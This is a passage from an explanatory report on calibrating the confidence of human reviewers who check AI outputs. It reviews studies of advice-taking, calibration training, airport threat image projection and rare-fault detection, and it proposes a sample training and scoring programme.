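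The sample was also very small. With 11 of 23 answers correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 67%. Because of the hard-easy effect, almost any group will look overconfident on a problem that half of it gets wrong. The survey is a reason to measure reviewers' calibration on difficult work, but it can't show how overconfident they usually are.

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, analysed six months of logs from an accounting system in which an AI model categorises each transaction and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects the category. The logs cover 541,621 reviews by 483 professional bookkeepers, who confirmed the model's prediction 71% of the time.

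The system did not ask bookkeepers how sure they were, so Sinha and Pandey tried to infer it from their behaviour. Bookkeepers scored higher if they had moderate review times, rarely reversed their own decisions, and made long unbroken runs of confirmations or corrections. As a stand-in for correctness, Sinha and Pandey checked whether each correction "survived", meaning no other reviewer later overturned it. They scored each bookkeeper separately for each client, which gave 3,579 bookkeeper-client pairs with at least 20 reviews. The table shows the pairs in which the bookkeeper rarely reversed her own decisions.

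| Sinha and Pandey's label | Survival rate used to form the group | Pairs | Behaviour score | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85% or more | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| Overconfident | Below 85% | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

The pairs with the worse results had the higher behaviour score, so a manager who rewarded reviewers for being decisive would have favoured those pairs.

The researchers used survival to form the groups, so some difference in survival was inevitable. The 5.2% average still needs explaining, especially since about 98.4% of corrections survived overall. If both figures count every correction equally, the 577 pairs must have made fewer than 2% of all corrections.

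Many of these bookkeepers may have corrected almost nothing. Someone who confirms everything produces one long run and has little to reverse, so she gets a high behaviour score. If the analysis gave pairs without any corrections a survival rate of zero, the "overconfident" group could consist largely of people who accept whatever the model suggests. Sinha and Pandey don't explain how they treated such pairs. This matters to managers because a reviewer who never objects needs different training from one who confidently makes wrong corrections.

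Survival is also a weak measure of correctness. A correction survives if nobody looks at it again. The measure also excludes the 71% of reviews in which the bookkeeper confirmed the prediction, so a bookkeeper who misses an error isn't penalized. Both researchers work for the vendor, and nobody outside the company has an independent set of correct answers to check the result against.

Sinha and Pandey also conclude that calibration is a stable trait, because the share of corrections that survived stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a bookkeeper's first week with a client to beyond her sixteenth. But nearly 99% of corrections survived in the first week, which left almost no room for improvement. The 577 pairs also made so few corrections that they could have improved greatly without changing the average. And the study measured experience with each client separately, so a bookkeeper with 20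 years in the profession counted as a beginner whenever she took on a new client.

### How overconfidence affects the use of advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting correct output is under-reliance. An overconfident reviewer should be especially prone to under-reliance, because she sees little reason to prefer the AI's answer to her own.

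Sieck and Arkes (2005) tested this idea with a simple statistical equation in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. In their first experiment, 114 students played lawyers and predicted whether prospective jurors would support letting a terminally ill patient end their own life. The students saw five facts about each juror, such as their age and how often they attended religious services. The jurors were real people who had answered a 1993 survey, so the researchers knew their views.

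About half the students could click a button to see the equation's prediction and the probability that it was right. The equation was right for 77% of the people whose answers the researchers had used to build it, and for 74% of the new people the students judged. The researchers told students the 77% figure and warned them that accuracy might be slightly lower for new people.

Students judged 120 jurors for practice and another 60 as a test. Some learned the correct answer after each practice case, but this feedback did not measurably improve their accuracy, reduce their overconfidence or lead them to use the equation more. They opened the equation for 30% of jurors, compared with 43% among students who received no feedback, a difference that could have been due to chance.

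Students with access to the equation got 65% of the test cases right, compared with about 62% for those without it. They would have got 74% by following the equation every time, and 70% by looking only at the juror's attitude to sex before marriage.

The students' overconfidence may explain why they used the equation so little. Those who couldn't see it were about 76% confident on average but right only about 62% of the time. Someone that confident would see little reason to click for an equation that is right 77% of the time.

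After the test, Sieck and Arkes asked students how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Students who had received feedback estimated 49%, and the others estimated 61%. Both groups had been right only about a quarter of the time.

Knowing more about a subject can make this problem worse. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people guessed which of three baseball players had won an award in each of 19 seasons. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident, but they used the rule less and got fewer answers right. Even experienced reviewers who know the subject well may therefore need calibration training.

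These results don't prove that overconfidence causes people to ignore advice. Sieck and Arkes tested this by trying to reduce overconfidence and seeing whether people then used the equation more. In their second experiment, ordinary calibration feedback didn't reduce overconfidence. In their third, enhanced calibration feedback did, and people then relied on the equation more and made better judgements.

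This is good evidence that training can change how people use advice, though lower confidence may not be the whole explanation. Feedback might also have taught people that the task was hard, which would be a reason to want help. Some people may avoid the equation for reasons that calibration training doesn't address. In the first experiment, students with more favourable attitudes to statistics tended to open it more often (a correlation of 0.54). A reviewer who dislikes AI may likewise ignore its advice even when she knows that she is often wrong.

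### Training people before they see the AI's advice

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of calibrating participants' confidence, then tested one of them with an AI system. Participants predicted other people's incomes from short profiles, as in Li and colleagues' study of confidence drift.

In a preliminary study by Ma and colleagues, 94 people gave their own prediction and confidence for 20 profiles, saw the AI's prediction, and then made a final decision. People who were worse calibrated tended to make more wrong decisions, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). The researchers interpret this as a link between calibration and appropriate reliance. But they counted every wrong final decision as inappropriate reliance, so the link could exist just because people who are bad at the task are also badly calibrated.

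The main comparison of methods involved 241 people and no AI. Each person judged 20 profiles. Three of the four groups used a method intended to improve their calibration, and the table compares them with the fourth, which received no training.

| Method | What people did | Calibration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking the opposite | Named facts that pointed the other way, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Better | Better |
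| Betting | Chose whether to stake up to 10 coins on each prediction | No significant difference | Better |
| Feedback | Judged 20 extra profiles beforehand, learned each answer, and saw a calibration curve | Better | Better |

Thinking the opposite resembles the exercise in which Koriat and colleagues asked people to write a reason against their answer. It worked here, but participants found it more mentally demanding than the other methods. It may also fail on other tasks. Sieck and Arkes note that Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982) found no such benefit for forecasts, and they also mention unpublished failures.

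Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed because the coins didn't matter enough to people. The largest stake was indeed worth only five cents, but the bet also had a flaw that larger stakes would not fix. A correct prediction won the amount staked, and a wrong one lost it. If a person stakes *b* coins and is right with probability *p*, her expected gain is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*b* = *b*(2*p* − 1).

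This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, so she should stake all 10 coins whether she is 55% or 95% sure. People who wanted the most coins therefore had no reason to work out how confident they were. An equivalent bet avoids this problem by having people compare their answer with a wheel whose odds they know.

Why the feedback worked is less clear. After each extra profile, people learned whether they had been right and whether their confidence had matched the result. They then saw their accuracy, their average confidence and a five-point calibration curve. Each point on the curve was based on about four answers, so luck alone would typically move it by more than 20 percentage points. The curve was therefore a poor guide to which confidence levels needed changing, but comparing overall confidence with accuracy may still have helped.

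The 20 extra profiles also gave this group practice with the correct answers, which the untrained group didn't have. People could have learned which facts predict a high income and become better calibrated because they were right more often. The medical interns who diagnosed X-rays improved in much the same way. A comparison group that saw the same 20 profiles and answers, but no figures about its confidence, would have separated the effect of this practice from the effect of the confidence feedback.

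Participants were poor judges of whether they needed training, so a manager can't identify miscalibrated reviewers by asking them. Participants who had received feedback or thought about the opposite answer were better calibrated than the untrained group, but they rated their own confidence as less appropriate.

Ma and colleagues then gave the feedback training to 57 people, left 60 untrained, and had both groups work with an AI system that was right on 75% of the profiles. Trained people were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. They also under-relied on the AI less, but did not over-rely on it any less.

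Trained people made more accurate final decisions than untrained people, but they were also more accurate before they saw any advice. They got 78% right on their own, more than the AI did, and the advice didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Their lower under-reliance may therefore just reflect better first answers, because someone who is already right doesn't need the AI's correction.

Cases where people and the AI initially disagreed are a better test of reliance. In those cases, trained people were not significantly more likely than untrained people to reach the right final answer. The experiment shows that a short training session can improve final decisions, but it provides little evidence that people became better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

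Following the more confident side reduced trained people's mistakes when the AI had high confidence and was right or had low confidence and was wrong, but increased them when it had low confidence and was right or had high confidence and was wrong. These last two cases, in which the AI's confidence is misleading, occur even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. The researchers chose ten profiles on which the AI was about 60% confident and right six times, and ten on which it was about 90% confident and right nine times. Its confidence was therefore misleading on seven of the 20 profiles: the six low-confidence answers that were right and the one high-confidence answer that was wrong.

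Despite these seven cases, it is sensible for a reviewer to take the AI's confidence into account. It was a useful guide in the other 13, and she can't tell in advance which cases will be the exceptions. But she should expect to make some mistakes by relying on it.

### Learning caution from an AI's probabilities

Most calibration training requires a trainer or at least a record of the trainee's answers. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tests whether people can improve just by watching an AI system express uncertainty. In the experiment, 300 novices judged from photographs whether white blood cells were "blasts", immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many. Three specialists had agreed on the correct answer for every cell.

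After studying 40 examples, participants went through three stages.

1. They gave the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast, and learned the correct answer each time.
2. They judged 100 more cells, and saw an AI system's prediction after each judgement instead of the correct answer.
3. They judged new cells without feedback or AI. A better Brier score in this stage gave them a better chance of winning a $4 bonus.

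Everyone saw predictions from the same AI model, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers displayed them in three ways. One group of 100 saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because the researchers had trained it to imitate human probability judgements. Another group saw corrected probabilities that matched the model's accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

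Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 in the first stage to about 0.041 in the last. This measure squares the errors, so the typical error fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The improvement was clearly larger than the small changes in the other two groups, so practice alone doesn't explain it.

The researchers also fitted a curve that shows how people's stated probabilities related to the true frequencies. The curve uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If *x* is the probability a person states and *P* is the actual chance that the cell is a blast, the curve is

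ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) + *β*.

Perfect calibration means *α* is 1 and *β* is 0. An *α* below 1 means people's probabilities are too extreme, and a nonzero *β* means they tend to overestimate or underestimate the chance of a blast across the whole scale.

In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, *α* rose from 0.291 to 0.547. If a person states 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 2.20. Multiplying this by the initial *α* of 0.291 gives 0.64, which converts back to odds of 1.9 to 1, or 65%. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities, with *β* set to zero for simplicity.

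| Stated chance of a blast | Actual chance before seeing the AI | Actual chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 65% | 77% |
| 95% | 70% | 83% |

After training, people's high probabilities were better calibrated, though still too high. People could have learned which cells were hard to classify, or just moved all their probabilities towards 50%. In the second case, someone who used to write 95% for a kind of cell where the correct figure was 70% would now write about 83%.

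The evidence favours general caution. All three groups classified slightly more cells correctly in the last stage. The group that saw the cautious probabilities also had a slightly higher discrimination score, but neither of its gains was measurably larger than the changes in the other two groups.

As a more direct test, they then used the fitted curve to correct each person's probabilities, which cancels out any general move towards 50%. If people had learned which cells were hard, their corrected probabilities should have become more spread out around the same average. For instance, someone whose corrected probability used to be 70% for each of ten cells might now have 90% for five of them and 50% for the other five. Those probabilities would be more useful to anyone acting on them.

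The corrected probabilities spread out very slightly, and no more in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw labels. The labels contained no information about which cells were uncertain, so if people had learned much about individual cells from the probabilities, the groups that saw them should have shown a greater spread. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers judged the result from graphs, so it doesn't exclude a small gain in discrimination.

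The cautious display probably worked because these novices were overconfident. At first, almost half of their answers were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. The AI's moderate probabilities matched the novices' ability better than its own. Moving towards such an AI's confidence helps correct a novice's overconfidence, but it would make an expert who is already too cautious even more so.

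People may not need an AI to learn this. Advice to avoid extreme answers might have helped as much, but the experiment had no group that received only that advice. It also tested people in the same session in which they saw the AI, so the improvement may not last or carry over to other work.

A company using this method would face a conflict between training and everyday decisions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites a 2022 finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that people can make more accurate decisions with an AI's help when its probabilities are more extreme. The researchers in the blood-cell experiment also oppose secretly misreporting an AI's confidence. They want its accurate probabilities to remain available and any altered version to be openly labelled and limited to a stated purpose such as training.

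### When better self-confidence improves joint results

Lower confidence can help a reviewer make better decisions with an AI, even if she can't tell her good verdicts from her bad ones. For example, an AI might be 90% confident on half the cases and 60% confident on the rest, and be right at exactly those rates, or 75% of the time overall. The reviewer is also right 75% of the time, however confident the AI is. When they disagree, she follows whichever is more confident.

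| Confidence the reviewer states | What happens when they disagree | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every case | She always keeps her own verdict | 75% |
| 75% on every case | She follows the AI when it is 90% confident | 82.5% |
| 95% on her stronger half and 55% on her weaker half, both accurate | She follows the AI on her weaker cases | 85% |

In this example, lowering the reviewer's confidence from 95% to 75% on every case raises joint accuracy by 7.5 points, because she now follows the AI when it is likely to be right. Better self-monitoring adds only 2.5 more points. It would matter much more if the AI showed the same confidence on every case, because the reviewer would then have only her own confidence to judge when she needed help.

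This also fits a result by Caplin and colleagues (2025), which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* summarises. They found that people with good calibration but little initial ability benefited especially from AI assistance. Such people know they are often wrong, so they are willing to take advice.

Better-calibrated confidence can't help a reviewer who has the same strengths and weaknesses as the AI. If both are right on 90% of one half of the cases and 60% of the other half, the result is 75% accuracy whichever of them she follows. Better calibration also can't correct an answer that both get wrong for the same reason, unless she is unsure enough to pass the case to someone else. If the AI is more accurate on every kind of case, training can at best teach her to defer to it, which raises their joint accuracy to the AI's.

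If the AI is overconfident, calibrating only the reviewer can make their final decisions less accurate. Suppose the AI shows 95% confidence on every case but is right 75% of the time, while the reviewer is right 85% of the time. Before training, she is 99% confident, so she keeps her own verdicts and the final decisions are 85% accurate. After training, she correctly states 85%, which is lower than the AI's 95%, so she follows the AI whenever they disagree and accuracy falls to 75%. Ma and colleagues therefore advise designers to check the AI's calibration before training its users.

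The benefit of calibrating a reviewer also depends on how the organisation combines its reviewers' verdicts. In the accounting system, the model learns from a majority vote among the bookkeepers who handled similar transactions for the same client. Sinha and Pandey estimated how much individual bookkeepers contributed to the model's accuracy, and found that contribution was related only to how many transactions a bookkeeper had reviewed, not to any of their measures of quality. If colleagues would outvote a reviewer's mistakes anyway, improving her calibration will rarely change the outcome.

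An organisation may gain more by improving its estimate of which AI outputs are wrong. Sinha and Pandey trained a second model to predict whether a bookkeeper would confirm each categorisation, then used past transactions to estimate the effect of checking only the 20% it rated least likely to be confirmed. Their results imply that, out of 1,000 transactions, bookkeepers would check 200 and correct about 185. About 76 others that needed correcting would go unchecked, compared with about 95 if the system chose cases by the original model's confidence.

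Sinha and Pandey attribute this improvement to better calibration, but their figures suggest it came from better discrimination. They measured how often each score ranked a confirmed transaction above a corrected one, where chance is 50%. The original model's confidence did so 66% of the time, or 67% after recalibration, while the second model's score did so 85% of the time.

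## Building calibration practice into the review of AI outputs

A company that wants well-calibrated reviewers will probably have to design the training itself. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) analysed 37 UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have training and authority, and a UK testing framework recommends checking whether non-technical users can spot invented output. Yorke reports no requirement for reviewers to state how sure they are, although the study did not look for this specifically. AI companies seldom publish their instructions to reviewers, so it is hard to know whether any ask reviewers to state their confidence. Some researchers do ask annotators for it. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the AI model in the blood-cell experiment learned from probabilities that skilled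 annotators had given for each cell.

Researchers have tested few of the design choices below on people who check AI output. Most of the evidence comes from airports, laboratory search tasks and the training experiments, and applying it to AI review is an inference.

### Where the correct verdicts come from

The quickest way to get cases with a known answer is to plant errors. A trainer takes an output that an expert has confirmed as sound and changes it, for example by altering a dose or adding a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. This takes minutes, and the trainer knows exactly what is wrong.

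Reviewers who practise on planted errors will become overconfident if those errors are easier to catch than the ones an AI system makes. For example, if a trainer changes a dose by hand, the new figure may contradict the next sentence, while an AI system that gets a dose wrong may repeat the wrong figure throughout. Trainers can instead reuse mistakes the system made, but someone had to catch those mistakes first, so the hardest ones to spot will be missing.

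Expert adjudication avoids this problem because experts can judge ordinary outputs, but it takes far more time. If two experts each spend 15 minutes on every output, 200 outputs take 100 hours in total. However, every reviewer can then practise on the same set.

Experts may also share the reviewers' blind spots. Suppose a reviewer passes 100 outputs with 90% confidence, and 20 of them are faulty. If the expert misses ten of the 20 for the same reason she did, 90 of her verdicts will be scored as correct. She will look perfectly calibrated when she is overconfident by ten points. A second expert with the same background may not help. Checking by a different method, such as running a piece of code instead of reading it, is safer.

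Leaving out cases on which experts disagree can make a practice set too easy. Yorke had the AI model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight versions of the instructions, and compared the results with labels from human coders. The standard version matched the human label on 69.6% of all the questions and, with no labels changed, on 79.0% of those where all eight versions agreed. These figures imply a match rate of only about 40% on the rest. Similarly, reviewers who look well calibrated on a practice set without disputed cases may be overconfident at work.

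Agreement between AI systems is a poor substitute for an expert. Yorke found 191 parliamentary questions on which all eight AI versions agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. The human label may sometimes be wrong, and some questions have two reasonable answers. For example, when an MP asked about a women's refuge that was short of money, the human coders filed the question under law and crime, while three of the eight versions chose social welfare.

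Later outcomes, such as customer complaints and program crashes, take the trainer almost no effort to collect, but they arrive late and usually cover only some of the outputs. Suppose a reviewer passes 1,000 outputs at 95% confidence and 950 are sound. Customers dispute 40 of the faulty ones and 20 of the sound ones. If she is scored only on those 60 outputs, she is right 33% of the time and looks far too confident, although she is perfectly calibrated. Treating every undisputed output as sound errs in the opposite direction, because it counts the ten errors that nobody noticed as correct verdicts. Sinha and Pandey made a similar assumption when they counted a bookkeeper's correction as right unless another reviewer overturned it.

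The trainer can avoid both errors by sending experts a random sample of outputs, whatever the reviewer decided and whether or not anyone complained.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have long planted test cases in routine work. With threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the system added it. If so, she examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, officers inspect the bag itself.

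Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to measure one screener's ability. To judge this, they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. The airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, so a screener would need to examine about 3,450 bags to complete 100 tests.

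The scores also predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted cases can measure real ability, though Buser and colleagues note that an earlier study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

The projected threats don't always look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. By their ratings, 34% of such images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. The screeners had just spent an hour learning about such flaws, so they may notice fewer during a shift. Even so, anyone who learns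 to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. A trainer who plants errors in AI output should put them where the system tends to make errors.

The kind of error used in practice matters too. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T, and students got no feedback on them. Mixing in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, and showing students where it was after each one, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When every extra trial contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other.

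By analogy, a company that plants only invented references may not help reviewers notice a missing side effect. Letters are very different from medical summaries, but planting several kinds of error takes little more work than planting one.

The airport system records only whether the screener found the threat. To measure calibration, a company would also have to ask reviewers to state their confidence. It would have to ask for every output, because reviewers could identify the test cases if only those had a confidence box. It would also need outputs known to be sound, to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms.

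### When faults are rare

Practice sets usually contain far more faults than real work does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that breast screening in North America is likely to find three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while the standard laboratory search task has a target in half the trials. Because of this difference, the confidence levels reviewers learn on practice sets can be badly wrong in real work.

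A hypothetical reviewer flags 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. The table shows her results for 1,000 outputs from a practice set that is half faulty and 1,000 from ordinary work in which 3% are faulty.

| | Practice set | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs she flags | 400 of 500 | 24 of 30 |
| Sound outputs she flags | 50 of 500 | 97 of 970 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 89% | 20% |
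| Chance that a passed output is sound | 82% | 99.3% |

If she learns from practice to write 89% beside a flag and 82% beside a pass, she will be perfectly calibrated on the practice set. In ordinary work, however, she will be overconfident by 69 points on her flags and underconfident by 17 on her passes. Overall, she will appear only slightly underconfident, because she is right on 90% of ordinary outputs and her average confidence is 83%. A trainer therefore needs separate calibration curves for flags and passes.

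A reviewer's practice figures can be converted to ordinary work if she flags faulty and sound outputs at the same rates in both. In the practice set, the odds that an output is faulty are 1 to 1 before review and 8 to 1 once she flags it, so a flag multiplies the odds by 8. In ordinary work, the odds before review are 3 to 97. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of about 0.25 to 1, or a 20% chance that a flagged output is faulty.

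But the two rates probably won't stay the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one and missed more targets, although their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found larger effects, so selective publication may have exaggerated the shift.

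Under the standard model for such tasks, if a reviewer with the same ability became cautious enough to flag only 3% of sound outputs, she would catch about 60% of faulty ones. In ordinary work, her flags would be right 38% of the time and her passes 98.7% of the time. The converted figures of 20% and 99.3% would also be wrong, but much closer than the original ones.

Feedback can increase this shift. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every trial, presumably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Feedback after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but that result comes from only six estimates in one publication. Becker and colleagues gave students feedback only on trials that contained a target, and detection improved. They think this happened because targets seemed more common, not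 because of feedback alone.

Making faults seem common may lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their students hardly ever raised false alarms. Reviewers who have just finished a practice set in which half the outputs are faulty might flag too many outputs for a while.

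The trainer can check his converted figures against a random sample of ordinary work, but flags are much easier to check than passes. If passes are right 99.3% of the time, an expert who rechecks 300 of them will find about two errors. Even if she finds none, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. The trainer can combine the team's results to estimate how often passes are right, but he can't tell whether a particular reviewer should write 99% or 99.5%. He should also leave planted errors out of this calculation, because planting errors in 3% of outputs would roughly double the number of faults.

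The same arithmetic applies to an automated checker that helps the reviewer. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students looked for faulty products with the help of an alarm system. Half the products were faulty, and the better of the two systems tested was right 90% of the time, whether it signalled a fault or not. If 3% of the products were faulty, the same system's alarms would be right only 22% of the time.

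Telling students after each decision whether they had been right helped them make better use of a good system, but it did not stop them from relying on a poor one, which the researchers had designed to be less accurate than the students. A reviewer may therefore need to see the checker's record directly, calculated for the fault rate in the work she reviews.

### What calibration saves

Better calibration saves money when it changes which outputs go to a second reviewer. Suppose a missed error costs 100, and a second review costs 10 and always catches the error. If an output has probability *p* of being sound, passing it costs 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. This is more than 10 whenever *p* is below 90%, so the reviewer should escalate any output she would otherwise pass with less than 90% confidence.

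Suppose passing a faulty output costs the company 100 and escalating an output costs 10. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of 20 outputs will pass them all, expecting one to be faulty and the company to lose 100. If she is right only 80% of the time, four are faulty and the company loses 400. Had she known that her true figure was 80%, she would have escalated all 20 at a cost of 200. Better discrimination would have saved more, because if she could have identified ten outputs as certainly sound, she would have escalated only the other ten, at a cost of 100.

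Underconfidence can be just as expensive. In the base-rate example, the reviewer passes 879 of 1,000 ordinary outputs, and six of those 879 are faulty. If she still relies on the 82% figure she learned in practice, she will escalate all 879, and the company will spend 8,790 to avoid errors that would cost 600.

The cut-off depends on how many errors the second review catches. If it catches only 80%, escalating an output saves 80 × (1 − *p*) on average, and the cut-off falls to 87.5%. Training should concentrate on the confidence levels where better calibration would change whether a reviewer escalates an output. A reviewer who says 99% and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, but she should pass the output either way because both figures are above the cut-off.

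### Training the reviewer or correcting her numbers

A company can also use software to correct a reviewer's stated confidence without changing her habits. If the verdicts she gave 95% confidence have been right 80% of the time, the software can treat each new 95% as 80%.

When a reviewer has given too few verdicts at each confidence level, the team can fit the log-odds curve from the blood-cell experiment to her whole record. With *β* at zero, the curve that turns a stated 95% into 80% has an *α* of 0.47. It also turns 80% into 66% and 99% into slightly less than 90%, so under the escalation rule even the outputs she passes at 99% would get a second review.

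This correction cancels any general shift in reviewers' confidence towards 50%, so training that teaches only that shift would leave the corrected numbers unchanged. A company that already corrects its reviewers' numbers would gain nothing from such training when deciding which outputs to escalate.

Using software to correct a reviewer's stated confidence is better than training her when someone else acts on her numbers, her record is long, and the work stays much the same. Training is better when she acts on her own confidence, for instance when she decides whether to open a source or overrule the AI, because software that adjusts her figure afterwards can't influence those decisions. Training may also be the only option for a new reviewer, who has no record to base a correction on, although the team's average calibration curve could serve as a rough start.

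Training a reviewer while software also adjusts her stated confidence can correct the same overconfidence twice. If she learns to write 80% where she used to write 95%, and the software still applies the curve fitted before the training, her 80% becomes 66%. The company would then escalate outputs that didn't need it. It should keep the numbers she entered and fit a new curve after any training. It should also watch for reviewers who raise their numbers because they know the software will lower them.

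### A sample programme

Nobody has tested the programme below as a whole. The last column gives the basis for each part.

| Part | Design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 10 outputs in about 20 minutes | Inference from airport screening |
| First test | 10 rounds, or 100 outputs | Evidence from calibration training |
| Difficulty | Half easy and half hard, sorted by other reviewers' results | Evidence on the hard-easy effect |
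| Faults | Half the outputs, of many kinds, and reviewers know the share | Inference |
| Feedback | Calibration curves for flags and passes, with five minutes of discussion | Evidence for curves with discussion; inference for separating them |
| Retest | 100 new outputs soon afterwards, and 100 more after six months or when the AI system changes | Inference from limited transfer |
| Discrimination | How often the reviewer is surer of a right verdict than of a wrong one, within each level of difficulty | Arithmetic |
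| Ordinary work | Stated confidence on every output, some planted errors, and expert checks of a random sample | Evidence for planted errors; inference for the rest |

Rounds are short because attention fades. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study in which screeners began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes when the workload was high. Reading summaries is different from screening bags, so a company should check whether its own reviewers get worse towards the end of a round.

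At two minutes per output, the three tests take ten hours per reviewer over six months. A typical reviewer will flag about 45 of the 100 outputs in a test and pass about 55, so each curve can have only two or three broad confidence groups. A company that trains many reviewers can create a control group by withholding feedback from a randomly chosen half of them until after the first retest.

After showing a reviewer her curves, the trainer should explain the errors she missed. Before she returns to ordinary work, he should show her what her results imply when faults are rare, such as the drop from 89% to 20% for flags. We don't know whether people can apply that lesson. The blood-cell experiment didn't test a change in the base rate, because participants knew that half the cells in every stage were cancerous.

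### Scores for pay or ranking

Once scores exist, managers will want to use them. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Scoring individual reviewers reliably takes more data than most companies will have. Buser and colleagues cite advice that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but that scores with consequences for individuals need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the standard formula they use, if 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 nearly 390. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day, 3% of them planted tests, would need more than a year of working days to complete 390. *Using Threat Image Projection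 Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends a large collection of threats that represent what screeners must find.

Reviewers can easily inflate their hit rate by flagging everything, and they can easily game calibration scores too. If pay must depend on a score, the average Brier score on a shared set of cases is safer, as long as there is no prize for the best score. Even then, reviewers may tell one another which outputs are planted. The airport study shows that scores can measure ability, but not that paying for them improves the work. Until someone tests that, a company would do better to use the scores for coaching.

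### Outputs that nobody can check

Calibration training can't work where nobody can establish the right verdict. A reviewer may have to judge whether an AI system's business plan is wise, or whether a long argument that no available expert can follow is sound. She can state 80% confidence in her verdict, but a trainer has no outcome to score it against.

Scoring is still possible in some of these cases. If checking every answer is too expensive, experts can check a small random sample. If the answer will arrive in a year, the trainer can score the record then. When experts disagree because a question has two reasonable answers, as with the MP's question about the refuge, the trainer can instead ask a question with a single answer, such as what share of experts would choose "law and crime".

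A reviewer can also judge an output in parts. She might state how confident she is that every source in the business plan exists and that every figure matches its source. Being well calibrated about those claims is useful, but it doesn't show how far to trust her judgment of the whole plan, which could fail even if its figures are accurate.

Transfer was limited in the training experiments, so there is little reason to expect calibration learned on checkable outputs to carry over to outputs that nobody can check. Those outputs are also likely to be harder, and people tend to be overconfident on hard questions. A reviewer whose training has shown that her 90% confidence is accurate on checkable work may also trust it on uncheckable work, where it deserves much less trust.

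A trainer can test this indirectly with questions that people could not answer at the time but have since settled. For example, reviewers might assess old AI-written forecasts with the identifying details removed, or arguments in which experts took months to find a flaw. If reviewers who are well calibrated on ordinary outputs become overconfident on these, the company should not rely on their stated confidence about outputs that people still cannot check.
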